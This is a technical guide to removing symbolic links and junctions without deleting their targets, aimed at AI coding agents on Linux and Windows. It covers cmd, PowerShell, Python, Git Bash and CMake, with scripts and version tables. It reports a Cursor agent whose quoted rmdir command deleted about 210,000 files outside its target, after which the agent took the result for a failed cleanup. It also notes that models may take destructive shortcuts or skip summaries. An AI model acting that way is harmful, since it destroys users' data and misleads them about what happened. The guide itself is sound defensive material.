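Some tools for other languages and shells don't count a junction as a link. The table shows the usual results for links created with Windows commands. WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on Windows.

| Test | Directory symbolic link | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, `LinkType` | `SymbolicLink` | `Junction` |
| Python, `os.path.islink(p)` | True | False |
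| Python 3.12 and later, `os.path.isjunction(p)` | False | True |
| Node, `fs.lstatSync(p).isSymbolicLink()` | True | True |
| Git Bash, `test -L "$p"` | True | True |
| WSL, `test -L "$p"` | True | True |

The false result from `islink` is the most dangerous for a deletion script. A Python script that uses `islink` to skip links before descending into directories is safe on Linux, but on Windows it treats `project\data` as a real directory and can delete the archive's files. It needs to test `os.path.islink(p) or os.path.isjunction(p)`.

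Python 3.8 to 3.11 have no `isjunction`, but a script can make the same check by comparing `os.lstat(p).st_reparse_tag` with `stat.IO_REPARSE_TAG_MOUNT_POINT`. Like `isjunction`, this check is also true for a volume mount point, which Node normally reports as a directory.

The disagreement comes partly from whether junctions are seen as links or as real directories. Python's developers debated which treatment suits a program that encounters one. For a function that copies a tree, entering a mount point can be the right behaviour. One participant wanted `lstat` to stop opening reparse points that aren't links, but acknowledged the objection that existing programs might depend on the old behaviour.

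Git Bash gets its Unix behaviour from a modified version of Cygwin, a library for running Unix programs on Windows. In Git Bash, `test -L` doesn't show which kind of link a path is. A message on Cygwin's mailing list (Sourceware, 2023) shows how a program can identify the kind by opening the reparse point and reading its tag after the Unix link test succeeds. The tag may belong to a symbolic link, a junction or volume mount point, or an app execution alias.

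Git is a separate program from Git Bash and may treat a junction as an ordinary directory even if the junction passes `test -L` in Git Bash. GitHub's *Treat mount point as symlink-like in finddata2dirent*, a proposed change to Git for Windows, shows directory-listing code that recognised only the symbolic-link tag.

PowerShell's `LinkType` is empty for a symbolic link made inside WSL, even though `test -L` in WSL is true. These links have their own reparse tag, `0xA000001D`. `fsutil` still prints this tag, which has its name-surrogate bit set to 1. Trail of Bits' *Why Windows can’t follow WSL symlinks* (2024) found in tests that WSL could open symbolic links and junctions made by Windows, but Windows could not follow symbolic links made by WSL.

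An agent that runs `test -L` in Git Bash and then deletes with a Windows command needs a second check in PowerShell. It must confirm that both shells resolve the path to the same location and report the same kind of link. In Git Bash, `/tmp/data` normally resolves to a path in the user's temporary directory, but PowerShell resolves it from the root of the current drive, usually to `C:\tmp\data`. A check in one shell and a deletion in the other could therefore act on two unrelated directories.

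To avoid this, the agent should write out the full Windows path, read its `LinkType` in PowerShell, and pass exactly the same path to the delete command. If `test -L` is true but `LinkType` is empty, it should query the reparse tag with `fsutil` before doing anything else.

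## Removing only the link on Windows

Once an agent has read `LinkType` and confirmed that `C:\Users\ana\project\data` is a junction, it can remove the junction by running `rmdir C:\Users\ana\project\data` in the command prompt, `cmd.exe`. `rmdir` doesn't work on a link to a file, because Windows deletes that kind of link as a file. Windows deletes a junction or other link to a directory as an empty directory. The wrong command may return an error, or it may delete the 1,200 files in `D:\archive\data`.

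### File links and directory links

On Windows, `DeleteFile` removes a file symbolic link and `RemoveDirectory` removes a directory symbolic link or a junction, whereas on Unix `unlink` removes every kind of symbolic link. In a bug report for Wine, Leidekker pointed out that a Windows program must therefore know the link's type before removing it. The program can't determine the type from the target, because the target may not exist.

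An agent can read the type from the link's own attributes or from its label in `dir /AL`.

The command that removes a link depends on the link's type, even when the target is of a different type. jpluimers (2016), in *Windows*, created a directory symbolic link and then a junction, both pointing to the file `desktop.ini`. `del` failed on both with "The directory name is invalid", and `rd` (short for `rmdir`) removed them.

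The table shows what the commands do in `cmd`, and what the `.Delete()` method does in PowerShell:

| What the path names | `del` | `rmdir` without `/s` | `.Delete()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| File symbolic link | Removes the link | Fails | Removes the link |
| Directory symbolic link or junction | Can delete the files in the target | Removes the link | Removes the link |
| Regular file | Deletes the file | Fails | Deletes the file |
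| Empty directory | Removes nothing | Removes the directory | Removes the directory |
| Directory with files | Deletes the files in it | Fails | Fails |

### Why del is dangerous on a directory link

Running `del` on a directory deletes the files inside but keeps the directory. If the directory is a junction, `del` deletes the target's files and leaves the junction in place. According to jpluimers, some online advice recommends `del` for removing a junction.

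His transcript doesn't test this, because its directory links point to a file and `del` had no directory to empty. But the warning is consistent with what `del` does to an ordinary directory, so an agent should assume that `del C:\Users\ana\project\data` empties the archive.

By default, `del` asks for confirmation before it deletes everything in a directory. The `/q` option turns off this prompt, and agents tend to add such options because they can't easily answer prompts. `del` doesn't delete files in subdirectories unless the command also has `/s`, but all 1,200 files in the example are at the top level.

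### rmdir without /s

`rmdir` is the safe choice for a directory link because `RemoveDirectory`, the function it calls, cannot delete files. Microsoft's *RemoveDirectoryW* states that the path must name an empty directory, except that a junction can be removed even if its target is not empty. The target remains available at its own path.

If the agent's check was wrong and `data` is a real directory with files in it, `rmdir` fails with "The directory is not empty" and deletes nothing. `unlink` on Linux and macOS gives slightly stronger protection because it fails on every directory, while `rmdir` deletes a real directory if it is empty. No files are lost in that case, but any permissions set on the directory are, and a program may need the directory to exist.

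Adding `/s` to `rmdir` removes the protection, just as adding `-r` to `rm` does. When run on a link, `rmdir /s /q` normally removes only the link. One CMake user found this for both symbolic links and junctions.

On Linux, `rmdir` fails on every link, but on Windows it can remove one, so software written for Unix can go wrong there. *mingw*, by Bétous and Schindelin, fixes an example in Git. During a rebase, Git deletes a log file and then removes its parent directories one by one until a removal fails. Some users had replaced `.git/logs` with a symbolic link. On Linux the removals stopped at the link, but on Windows Git removed the link and continued.

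According to their patch, the target's contents were lost as well. This claim conflicts with the CMake user's test and with Microsoft's statement that removing a junction doesn't affect its target. The patch made Git's own version of the call behave as the call does on Linux.

A link may stay visible for a while after it is removed. According to Microsoft, `RemoveDirectory` marks a directory for deletion, and Windows deletes it once every program has closed its handle to it. An agent that still sees `data` after a successful `rmdir` should wait and check again before trying a more forceful command.

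### The .Delete() method in PowerShell

PowerShell can check the link and remove it through the same object, which saves the agent from choosing between `del` and `rmdir`:

```
$p = 'C:\Users\ana\project\data'
$i = Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $p -ErrorAction Stop
if ($i.LinkType -notin 'SymbolicLink','Junction') {
  throw "stop: not a symbolic link or junction"
}
$i.Delete()
```

`Get-Item` returns a file object for a file link and a directory object for a directory link, and the object's `.Delete()` method uses the deletion call for that type. If another process replaces a junction with a real directory after the agent checks the path, `.Delete()` fails unless that directory is empty.

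The brackets must stay empty. `.Delete($true)` asks for recursive deletion, so on a real directory it deletes the contents too.

The script also accepts volume mount points, so if the target is a whole volume, the agent should ask the user first. Windows has a separate command for detaching a volume from a directory, `mountvol` with the `/d` option.

### Remove-Item across PowerShell versions

`Remove-Item` is PowerShell's general delete command, and its treatment of links has changed between versions. An agent can run it by accident because `del`, `rd` and `rmdir` are all aliases for it in PowerShell on Windows, according to Microsoft's *Remove-Item* documentation. To run the `rmdir` described above from PowerShell, an agent has to write `cmd /c rmdir` followed by the path.

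The most informative test comes from *NETでディレクトリを消すのがこんなに面倒なわけがない* (2019), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita about how much trouble it is to delete a directory in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. The test directory contained a text file, a symbolic link to the directory `src1` and a junction to `src2`. Each target held one file. The author ran the same recursive `Remove-Item` command in two versions of PowerShell.

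The table's rows for directories containing links come from this test. The rows for version 3.0 come from brianlow's transcript in *rmdir deletes children through junction* (2014). The remaining rows come from a Stack Overflow discussion that Mastacheata started.

| Version | Command | Prompt or error | The link | Files in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` on a directory containing both links | None reported | Both removed | Deleted in both targets |
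| 3.0 | `rmdir` on a junction | Prompt, then an error asking for `-Force` | Stays | Kept |
| 3.0 | `rmdir -Force` on the same junction | Prompt | Not checked | Deleted |
| 5 | `Remove-Item -Force -Confirm:$False` on a junction | Prompt | Removed | Kept |
| 5.1 | `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` on a junction | None | Removed | Not stated |
| 5.1 | `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` on a directory symbolic link | Error | Stays | Not stated |
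| 5.1 | `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` on a directory containing both links | Error | Junction removed, symbolic link stays | Kept in both targets |

Target files disappeared only in PowerShell versions 2.0 and 3.0. According to the Qiita post, the developers fixed this in PowerShell issue 621 on GitHub. The remaining problem in version 5.1 was that `Remove-Item` failed to remove symbolic links. It stopped with an error about mismatched reparse tags and left both the link and the text file in the directory.

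The confirmation prompt does not reliably show whether the target's contents will be deleted. In version 3.0, it warned that "all children will be removed with the item", and after brianlow answered "y", the file in the target was gone. In version 5, a similar warning still appeared, but Matt, who answered the Stack Overflow question, found that "Y" deleted only the junction.

An agent also can't easily avoid the confirmation prompt. Microsoft says that `Remove-Item` prompts whenever a folder contains items and the command lacks `-Recurse`, and that `-Confirm:$false` doesn't suppress the prompt. Adding `-Recurse` suppresses it, but if the path is a real directory, the command then deletes its contents without asking. Microsoft's page doesn't describe what happens to links, so an agent has no documented behavior to rely on, even in a current version of PowerShell. `.Delete()` is more predictable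 and doesn't prompt.

Microsoft announced in *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025) that it would remove version 2.0 from Windows 11 version 24H2 starting in August 2025 and from Windows Server 2025 starting in September 2025. On those systems, a script that specifies version 2 runs in 5.1 instead. Older computers may still have version 2.0, and Microsoft offers a way to reinstall it temporarily, so an agent on an unfamiliar machine should check `$PSVersionTable.PSVersion` before running someone else's cleanup script.

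### Why fsutil reparsepoint delete is not a removal command

`fsutil reparsepoint delete` removes only the link data. Running it on the junction therefore leaves the archive safe, but `data` remains in the project as an ordinary empty directory.

The leftover directory can mislead people and cause unnoticed errors in programs. An analysis script that used to fail when the dataset was missing may now find `data`, read zero files and finish normally. Another program may write new results there that were meant for the archive.

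Ponderworthy's *How to Delete an NTFS Junction or Symbolic Link* recommends running `fsutil reparsepoint delete` on a link and then `rmdir /s /q` on the empty folder that remains. The advice followed a near-disaster while deleting a `C:\Windows.old` folder left by a Windows 10 upgrade, in which every user's subfolder was a junction to that user's live profile.

Plain `rmdir` removes the junction directly, so the first step and `/s` are unnecessary. The two-step method is also riskier if the agent gets the path wrong. `fsutil` fails on a real directory because there is no reparse point to delete, but an agent that ignores the error and then runs `rmdir /s /q` deletes the directory and its contents.

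### Recursive removal in CMake and .NET

A program that deletes a whole directory has to handle any links inside it. Two bug reports for CMake, a tool for building software, describe different ways this has gone wrong.

In *Peculiar behavior with FILE(REMOVE_RECURSE ...) and junction points*, a user of CMake 3.12.1 on Windows 10 tried to delete a directory that contained a junction. CMake reported no error and left the junction's target alone, but the parent directory remained and the junction had become an empty directory, much as if someone had run `fsutil reparsepoint delete` on it. A second call removed both directories.

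The second report, *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows*, covers version 3.12.0 and versions 3.14.1 to 3.14.4. It describes a more serious bug, which appeared when the user passed the link itself to the command:

| What the user passed to `cmake -E remove_directory` | Result | Files in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A directory symbolic link | CMake followed the link | Deleted |
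| A junction | CMake followed the junction | Deleted |
| A directory containing a symbolic link | CMake removed the directory and the link | Kept |
| A directory containing a junction | CMake removed the junction, then failed on the directory | Kept |

CMake emptied the link's target when the link was the path given on the command line, but not when the link was inside the directory being removed. Haskell's `removeDirectoryRecursive` had the same weakness. An agent asked to remove the link `project\data` would risk emptying the target, because it would pass the link itself as the path.

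The Qiita author also ran into a milder bug in .NET. Calling `.Delete($true)` on the test directory removed both links and left both targets intact, but it gave an error and didn't remove the directory itself. A second attempt succeeded. The author couldn't explain the first failure.

GitHub's coding agent wrote a fix with an explanation in February 2026, Copilot (2026), in *Fix Directory.Delete(path, recursive*. Junctions and volume mount points share a reparse tag, and .NET treated them alike:

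1. It found an entry with the shared tag and called `DeleteVolumeMountPoint`, which always fails on a junction.
2. It stored that error.
3. It called `RemoveDirectory`, which removed the junction correctly.
4. It found the stored error and left the parent directory in place.

The fix discards the error from the first call if `RemoveDirectory` succeeds. It also adds a test in which a non-recursive delete removes a junction without following it. A .NET developer merged the change on 28 February 2026, but existing PowerShell installations may not include it. The original reporter reproduced the bug in PowerShell 5.1 and 7.2.11.

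The error message is also misleading. Without administrator rights, the user saw "Access to the path 'link' is denied", and with them, "The parameter is incorrect". An agent that takes the first message literally may ask for administrator rights, which only changes the error message. It should first check what is left in the directory.

### Python's shutil.rmtree and os.unlink

`shutil.rmtree` mishandled junctions for years because `os.path.islink` returns false for them. Fauske reported in *shutil.rmtree fails when target has an internal* that `rmtree` failed on a directory tree containing a junction. He encountered the problem with `lerna`, a JavaScript tool that routinely creates junctions. A separate report described `rmtree` following junctions.

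As of Python 3.8, `rmtree` no longer deletes the contents of a junction's target. In *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, Sun (2021) closed the second report as out of date and explained that `rmtree` now handles junctions as if they were symbolic links. It removes a junction it finds inside a tree but refuses one passed to it directly. Python's *gh-99547*, which added `isjunction`, later moved the special handling out of a separate block of code in `shutil`.

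In Python 3.7 and earlier, an agent should not run `rmtree` on Windows if the tree might contain junctions. Newer versions are safer but still lack the protection against swapped directories that Python has on Linux, so `shutil.rmtree.avoids_symlink_attacks` is `False` on Windows.

In Python, `os.unlink(p)` is the best way to remove a single link. It removes file links, directory symbolic links and junctions. It is stricter than `rmdir` because it fails on any real directory, even an empty one, and the same call works on all three systems. It also deletes regular files, so the script still has to check that the path is a link first.

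### rm in Git Bash

Git Bash recognises a junction as a link, so plain `rm` should remove the junction and leave the target alone. An agent should omit `-r` for the same reason as on Linux. `rmdir` in Git Bash follows Unix rules and should fail on a link, unlike `rmdir` in `cmd`.

In Git Bash, `ln -s` makes a copy by default instead of a symbolic link, according to Git for Windows. If Ana ran `ln -s /d/archive/data data` there, `data` may be a second copy of the 1,200 files. She might still call it a link, and she might have edited the copy since. `test -L data` is false for a copy, and the agent should tell her that `data` is not a link before deleting anything.

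Recursive removal has also gone wrong in Cygwin, the library behind Git Bash. In *Deleting a directory with the same name as a shortcut deletes everything*, Franke (2022) replied to Oskar Skog, a user who had found a bug in Cygwin 3.3.5. Skog's script created a directory `foo` beside an empty file, `Foo.lnk`, and ran `rm -rf foo`, then repeated both steps. He reported that it deleted everything in the current working directory. The report doesn't show whether any version of Git Bash had the bug.

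For a link made by Windows, `.Delete()` in PowerShell avoids these differences.

### Trailing backslashes and nested quotes

On Windows, a backslash at the end of a quoted path can change how a program reads the rest of the command. Programs usually receive their arguments as one line of text and split it themselves. Many treat `\"` as a literal quotation mark, so the last backslash in `"D:\path\"` escapes the closing quote.

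For example, suppose an agent runs a program called `tool` with two arguments:

```
tool "D:\my files\" report.txt
```

The program reads the quote after `files` as a literal character, so it gets a single argument, `D:\my files" report.txt`. Removing the trailing backslash fixes this. A drive's root needs its backslash, so the agent has to double it there, as in `"D:\\"`.

`cmd` uses different rules and doesn't treat a backslash as an escape character. A command written for one set of rules can therefore change its meaning when another shell passes it to `cmd`. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, blamed this kind of quoting failure for the loss of most of the data on a work drive. On 28 July 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Grok 4.5, tried to delete a temporary folder with this command:

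```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

The drive's change journal recorded some 210,000 file deletions in about 40 seconds. The error output listed paths far outside the folder, such as `\CursorData` and `\System Volume Information`. The agent took the exit code, 32, and the folder's continued existence as signs that the cleanup had failed.

The user thought that a trailing backslash had escaped the closing quote, and that having the folder being deleted as the shell's working directory had contributed. Cursor staff agreed in a reply that this quoting can make the deletion target the root of the drive.

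The logged command suggests a slightly different mechanism. The folder's path doesn't itself end in a backslash, but there is one before each inner quote, apparently to escape the quote for another program. `cmd` may have read the first of these as the path `\`, which means the root of the current drive. This fits the evidence, because the working directory was on drive D and the paths in the error output start from that drive's root, but the report doesn't include a test that would confirm it.

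Following a link did not cause the failure. The target was an ordinary folder, and the user ruled out a junction between the `AppData` folder and drive D as the cause. Checking `LinkType` would not have prevented the loss, because the path the agent meant to delete was correct.

Afterwards, Aleksey_Nm installed a script that checks each command before Cursor runs it. It blocks a recursive deletion if the working directory is inside the target, if a backslash comes before the closing quote, or if the target is the root of a drive. Any other deletion needs the user's approval. Cursor's staff called such scripts the strongest safeguard available on Windows, where Cursor has no sandbox for terminal commands.

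An agent removing a link can avoid nested quotes by running `.Delete()` in PowerShell with the path in a single-quoted string. If it has to use `cmd`, leaving out `/s` limits the damage, because `rmdir \` without `/s` cannot delete a drive's files.

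## The full procedure for an agent, with worked examples

The steps are the same on Linux, macOS and Windows, but the commands differ. The agent checks that the path is a link, compares what it finds with the user's request, removes only the link, and confirms that the target is still there.

### The steps in order

1. Take one literal path, with no wildcards.
2. Strip any trailing slashes or backslashes.
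3. Resolve the parent directory but leave the final component as it is.
4. Test the final component without following it, and stop if it isn't a link.
5. Read the target and record it.
6. Compare the entry and its target with what the user asked for.
7. Remove the entry with a non-recursive command.
8. Check that the link is gone and the target remains.
9. Report both facts to the user.

It helps to go through the list twice. On the first pass, the agent stops after step 6, before changing anything, and decides whether it needs to ask the user anything. In the running example, `readlink project/data` prints `/mnt/archive/data`, and `ls -A project/data/ | wc -l` prints 1200. The second command uses a trailing slash to count the files in the target, which is safe because `ls` only reads.

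On the second pass, a single command repeats the checks and removes the link. The agent writes the entry and the target from the first pass into the command as expected values. If either has changed, the command stops.

### The Bash version

```
(
  stop() { echo "STOP: $1"; exit 2; }
  p='project/data/'
  want_entry='/home/ana/project/data'
  want_text='/mnt/archive/data'

  while [ "${#p}" -gt 1 ] && [ "${p%/}" != "$p" ]; do p=${p%/}; done
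  case $p in ''|/|.|..|*/.|*/..) stop "'$p' cannot name a link" ;; esac
  parent=$(realpath -- "$(dirname -- "$p")") || stop "cannot resolve the parent"
  entry=${parent%/}/${p##*/}

  [ -L "$entry" ] || stop "no symbolic link at $entry"
  text=$(readlink -- "$entry") || stop "cannot read $entry"
  [ "$entry" = "$want_entry" ] || stop "the path leads to $entry"
  [ "$text" = "$want_text" ] || stop "the link leads to $text"
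  target=$(realpath -- "$entry" 2>/dev/null) || target=

  command rm -- "$entry" || stop "rm failed"
  if [ -L "$entry" ] || [ -e "$entry" ]; then stop "$entry still exists"; fi
  echo "removed: $entry -> $text"
  if [ -e "$target" ]; then
    n=$(command ls -A "$target" | wc -l)
    echo "target: $target," $n "entries"
  else
    echo "target: missing or inaccessible"
  fi
)
```

The table explains each line and gives the result when the agent runs the script in `/home/ana`.

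| Line | What it does | Result for `project/data/` |
|---|---|---|
| `( ... )` | Runs everything in a subshell, a copy of the shell that ends at the closing parenthesis | No output |
| `stop()` | Defines a function that prints a reason and ends the subshell | No output |
| `p=` | Takes the path literally, because the shell expands nothing inside single quotes | `project/data/` |
| `want_entry=`, `want_text=` | Hold the expected entry and the expected stored path | The values from the first pass |
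| `while` | Strips the trailing slashes | `project/data` |
| `case` | Stops at paths such as `/` and `data/.` | No match, so the script continues |
| `parent=` | Resolves any links above the final component | `/home/ana/project` |
| `entry=` | Adds the final component back unchanged | `/home/ana/project/data` |
| `[ -L "$entry" ]` | Stops unless the entry is a symbolic link | True |
| `text=` | Reads the path stored in the link | `/mnt/archive/data` |
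| The two comparisons | Stop if the entry or the stored path isn't the expected one | Both true |
| `target=` | Finds where the link finally leads, only for the check afterwards | `/mnt/archive/data` |
| `command rm` | Removes the entry, without `-r` or `-f` | No output |
| `if [ -L "$entry" ]` | Stops if a link or anything else is still at that path | False, so the script continues |
| The remaining lines | Print what the script removed and what is left in the target | The two lines below |

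```
removed: /home/ana/project/data -> /mnt/archive/data
target: /mnt/archive/data, 1200 entries
```

If a colleague has replaced the link with a real directory, the script instead prints `STOP: no symbolic link at /home/ana/project/data` and removes nothing. For `project/data/old`, where `old` is itself a link inside the archive, it prints `STOP: the path leads to /mnt/archive/data/old`, because that link is outside the project.

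The `readlink` line also stops the script if another process has replaced the link with a file or directory since the previous line ran.

The parentheses matter in harnesses that run every command in the same Bash process, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents. Without the parentheses, `exit` would end that process and lose the session. If the agent also left out `exit`, Bash would print the reason for stopping and then run `rm` anyway.

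The script prints its results because an exit status may not reach the agent. The sample code in the same guide returns only the text that a command prints, so a bare `test -L project/data` gives an empty result whether or not the path is a link. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presents a similar problem because, according to Anthropic's documentation, it treats an exit status of 1 from `test` as a valid result, not a failure.

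Claude Code also applies the aliases and functions from the user's shell startup file to every command. Many people define `rm` as `rm -i`, which asks for confirmation, and some replace it with a program that moves files to a trash folder. Writing `command rm` bypasses either replacement.

### The PowerShell version

```
& {
  $ErrorActionPreference = 'Stop'
  $p    = 'C:\Users\ana\project\data\'.TrimEnd('\')
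  $want = 'D:\archive\data'

  $i = Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $p
  if ($i.FullName -ne $p) { throw "STOP: $p is not a full path" }
  for ($d = Split-Path -Parent $p; $d; $d = Split-Path -Parent $d) {
    if ((Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $d).LinkType) { throw "STOP: $d is a link" }
  }
  $type = $i.LinkType; $target = "$($i.Target)"
  if ($type -notin 'SymbolicLink','Junction') { throw "STOP: $p is not a link" }
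  if ($target -ne $want) { throw "STOP: $p leads to $target" }

  $i.Delete()
  if (Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $p -ErrorAction Ignore) { throw "STOP: $p still exists" }
  "removed: $type $p -> $target"
  $full = [IO.Path]::Combine((Split-Path -Parent $p), $target)
  if (Test-Path -LiteralPath $full) {
    "target: $full, $(@(Get-ChildItem -Force -LiteralPath $full).Count) entries"
  } else { "target: missing or inaccessible" }
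}
```

The script works like this:

- `& { ... }` runs the block in its own scope, so its variables and settings don't affect the rest of the session.
- `$ErrorActionPreference = 'Stop'` makes every error end the script.
- `$p` holds the path without its trailing backslash, and `$want` holds the expected target.
- `Get-Item` reads the entry itself and fails if the path is missing.
- The `FullName` comparison rejects relative paths. It also catches the root `C:\`, which loses its backslash and becomes `C:`, PowerShell's name for the current directory on that drive.
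- The `for` loop goes up through the parent directories and stops if one of them is a link. PowerShell has no built-in command like `realpath`, so the script refuses such a path instead of resolving it.
- The next line saves the link's type and target, because PowerShell can't read them after the removal.
- The two `if` lines stop unless the entry is a symbolic link or junction with the expected target. A volume mount point passes the type test but fails the target test.
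- `$i.Delete()` removes the entry without recursion.
- The `Get-Item` line after it stops if something is still at the path.
- `$full` turns a relative target into a full path, starting from the link's directory, and the last lines print the number of entries there.

For the junction in the Windows example, the output is:

```
removed: Junction C:\Users\ana\project\data -> D:\archive\data
target: D:\archive\data, 1200 entries
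```

The agent should send the script to PowerShell directly or save it in a file, because passing it through Bash or `cmd` adds another layer of quoting.

### Why the check and the removal belong in one command

An agent's tool calls can be seconds or minutes apart, and the path may lead somewhere else by the second call. In Claude Code, one cause of the delay is waiting for approval. By default, it runs a set of read-only commands without asking, but other commands, such as `rm`, need the user's approval, and the prompt never times out. If Ana is at lunch when the prompt appears, a check from an earlier tool call may be an hour old when she approves the removal. If the command that removes the link also includes the check, the check runs after she approves, and the prompt shows her the expected entry and target.

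The working directory can change between calls too. Claude Code runs each Bash command in a separate process and carries the working directory over only if it stays inside the project or another directory the user has added. Suppose Ana starts a session in `/home/ana/project` and asks the agent to remove an old link, `data`, from `/home/ana/project-old`:

1. The agent runs `cd /home/ana/project-old && readlink data` and finds the link.
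2. `/home/ana/project-old` is outside the project, so Claude Code resets the working directory to `/home/ana/project` and adds a notice to the output.
3. The agent overlooks the notice and runs `rm data`, which removes `/home/ana/project/data`, a link that Ana still uses.

In Claude Code, a subagent (a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task) never keeps a change of directory from one command to the next. The harness in Anthropic's developer guide keeps the change until the session restarts, for example after a command hangs. An agent that doesn't know which harness it is running in can't rely on either behaviour.

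Some models also send several tool calls in one response. If an agent sends `test -L project/data` and `rm project/data` as separate calls in the same response, the harness runs `rm` even if the test fails, because the agent requested the removal before seeing the test's result. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for parallel calls that tells the model to make dependent calls one after another, but a single command enforces that order without relying on the model.

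Software for people sometimes combines the steps too. PowerShell Gallery's *Remove-Junction.ps1* tests whether the path is a junction, deletes it if so, and otherwise writes an error. It supports PowerShell's `-WhatIf` option, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The error message is the same for a missing path and a real directory, so an agent would need another check to tell them apart.

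A different script on PowerShell Gallery combines the steps but uses dangerous commands. After confirming that the path is a symbolic link to a directory, it runs `rmdir /s /q`, which would delete a whole tree if a real directory replaced the link after the check. It appears to pass everything else to `del`, including junctions, and `del` can empty the directory a junction points to.

Combining the check and the removal shortens the gap between them to a fraction of a second, but the path could still change in that time, so the removal must still be non-recursive.

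Some harnesses reject combined commands. The sample validator in Anthropic's developer guide rejects commands that contain `&&`, and its list of allowed programs doesn't include `rm`. If a harness allows `unlink` but not combined commands, the agent can check the full path and then run `unlink /home/ana/project/data` in the next call. This is less safe because the link may change between the two calls, but `unlink` won't delete a directory. If the harness blocks removal, the agent should tell the user instead of looking for a way around it.

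### What to do with each result

The table assumes that the user asked the agent to remove a link at the path.

| What the agent finds | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A link with the expected target | Remove | The target stays. |
| A dangling link that the user named | Remove | The link has no target to lose, and the agent can recreate it from the stored path. |
| A real directory | Stop | The path isn't a link, and the directory may hold the only copy of the files. |
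| A file with more than one hard link | Ask | Removing this name keeps the contents only while another name exists, and the user may not know where that is. |
| A mount point | Stop | Deleting its contents deletes the original files. The user may want to unmount it instead. |
| A shortcut or alias file | Ask | Deleting it is safe for the target, but the user may have meant a different entry. |
| A missing path | Stop | The user may have misspelled the path, or someone may have removed the link already. |
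| A failed query | Stop | The agent doesn't know what is at the path. |

The Bash script can't tell a mount point from an ordinary directory, or a hard link from an ordinary file. It stops at all four because none is a symbolic link. The agent can then run the more specific checks to explain why the script stopped.

A dangling link is a special case when the user hasn't named it. ABS Guide's *7.2. File test operators*, part of a handbook on Bash scripting, includes a script that lists dangling links and suggests passing the list to `rm`. But a link also becomes dangling when someone unplugs or unmounts the disk that holds its target. If Ana's archive disk is offline during such a cleanup, the command removes the link `project/data`, which is still missing when the disk comes back. An agent that finds dangling links during a general cleanup should list them with their stored paths and ask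 the user before removing any.

If any step returns an error, the agent must stop. It must not repeat the command with `-r`, `-f`, `/s`, `-Recurse` or `-Force`, even if the error message suggests it. In the discussion Mastacheata started, one user found that `-Force` deleted only the junction in PowerShell 5, but a forced retry in version 3.0 deleted the file in the target. An agent that has learned from one version that `-Force` is harmless can therefore lose files on another.

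Anthropic's prompting guide gives developers a similar rule for their prompts: when the model meets an obstacle, "do not use destructive actions as a shortcut". The guide includes this rule because Claude Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files or take other actions that are hard to reverse. But an instruction only makes a forced retry less likely, while the scripts have no recursive command to fall back on.

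After stopping, the agent can still run read-only checks to find out what went wrong. It should then tell the user what it found and wait before changing anything.

### What the user's words refer to

Even a correct check doesn't show what the user wants. "Remove the link" refers to the entry. "Delete the 2019 photos" may refer to the contents, because someone who says this probably wants the pictures gone or the disk space back. If `project/photos-2019` is a link, removing it achieves neither. "Delete the data folder" is ambiguous when `data` is a link, since the user may not know that the folder is stored in the archive.

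The consequences of a wrong guess are very unequal:

| | The user meant the link | The user meant the files |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removes only the link | The task is done. | The files remain, and the user can ask again. |
| The agent deletes the files | The user loses 1,200 files. | The agent has deleted the files as asked. |

The agent should therefore never delete the target on the strength of an ambiguous request. Removing only the link is the safer guess, but it can still cause trouble. A program may depend on `project/data`, and a user who has to delete personal data may believe that the files are gone. A short question avoids both problems:

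> `project/data` is a link to `/mnt/archive/data`, which contains 1,200 files. Should I remove only the link and keep the files, or delete the files in the archive too?

The question gives both locations and the number of files, so the user can see what could be deleted. "Are you sure you want to delete `project/data`?" would be much less useful, because a user could answer yes meaning either the link or the files. If the user wants to delete the files, the agent should treat that deletion as a separate task on `/mnt/archive/data`, not as a reason to add `-r` to the command for the link.

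If the user wrote "remove the link `project/data` but keep the archive" and the agent finds a link to the archive at that path, it doesn't need to ask, because the user has already answered the question. The same applies if the user said earlier in the conversation that the project no longer needs the dataset but other projects do.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, supports this balance. It says that an agent unsure of the user's goals should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause, and gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files on it. But it also says the model should avoid trivial questions, because frequent requests for confirmation could lead users to approve everything automatically. After many needless questions about links, a user may well approve a harmful deletion without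 checking it.

Anthropic's sample instruction is stricter and lists file deletion among the actions that need confirmation. Read literally, it would require the agent to ask before removing any link. But when a user explicitly asks to remove a particular link, that request seems to be enough confirmation, and recreating the link takes one command.

Claude Code can ask the user a multiple-choice question, which normally stays open until the user responds. An optional setting closes it after 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, and the agent then continues on its own judgment. An unanswered question doesn't give the agent permission, so if this happens, it should leave both the link and the files in place, continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and ask again later.

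### Checking and reporting the result

After removing the link, the agent should check the entry and the target separately, because a success message from `rm` doesn't show whether the target is intact. For the target, it should compare the number of files with the count from its first pass, because an emptied archive would still pass a check that the directory exists. A small difference may mean only that another program has added or removed a file.

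If the PowerShell script reports that the entry still exists, another program may still have it open, so the agent should check again later without retrying the removal.

A report to Ana could be as short as this:

> I removed the link `/home/ana/project/data`. The archive at `/mnt/archive/data` is still there, with 1,200 entries. You can restore the link with `ln -s /mnt/archive/data /home/ana/project/data`.

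The agent can include the last sentence because it recorded the stored path before removing the link. When an agent does something irreversible, OpenAI recommends documenting the actions and explaining how to reverse them, which takes only one line here. If the stored path was relative, the agent should use it unchanged in the `ln` command, because the new link will be in the same directory as the old one. On Windows, the agent also needs to know the link's type, since junctions and symbolic links require different commands.

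Anthropic warns that its recent models may skip the summary after a tool call and go straight to the next action, so developers may have to ask for the report explicitly. Its guide also includes an instruction for agents that handle financial records to claim that a check was done only if a tool result showed it. The same rule suits file removal. If the script printed `target: missing or inaccessible`, the agent should tell Ana, even if it expects the files to be safe.

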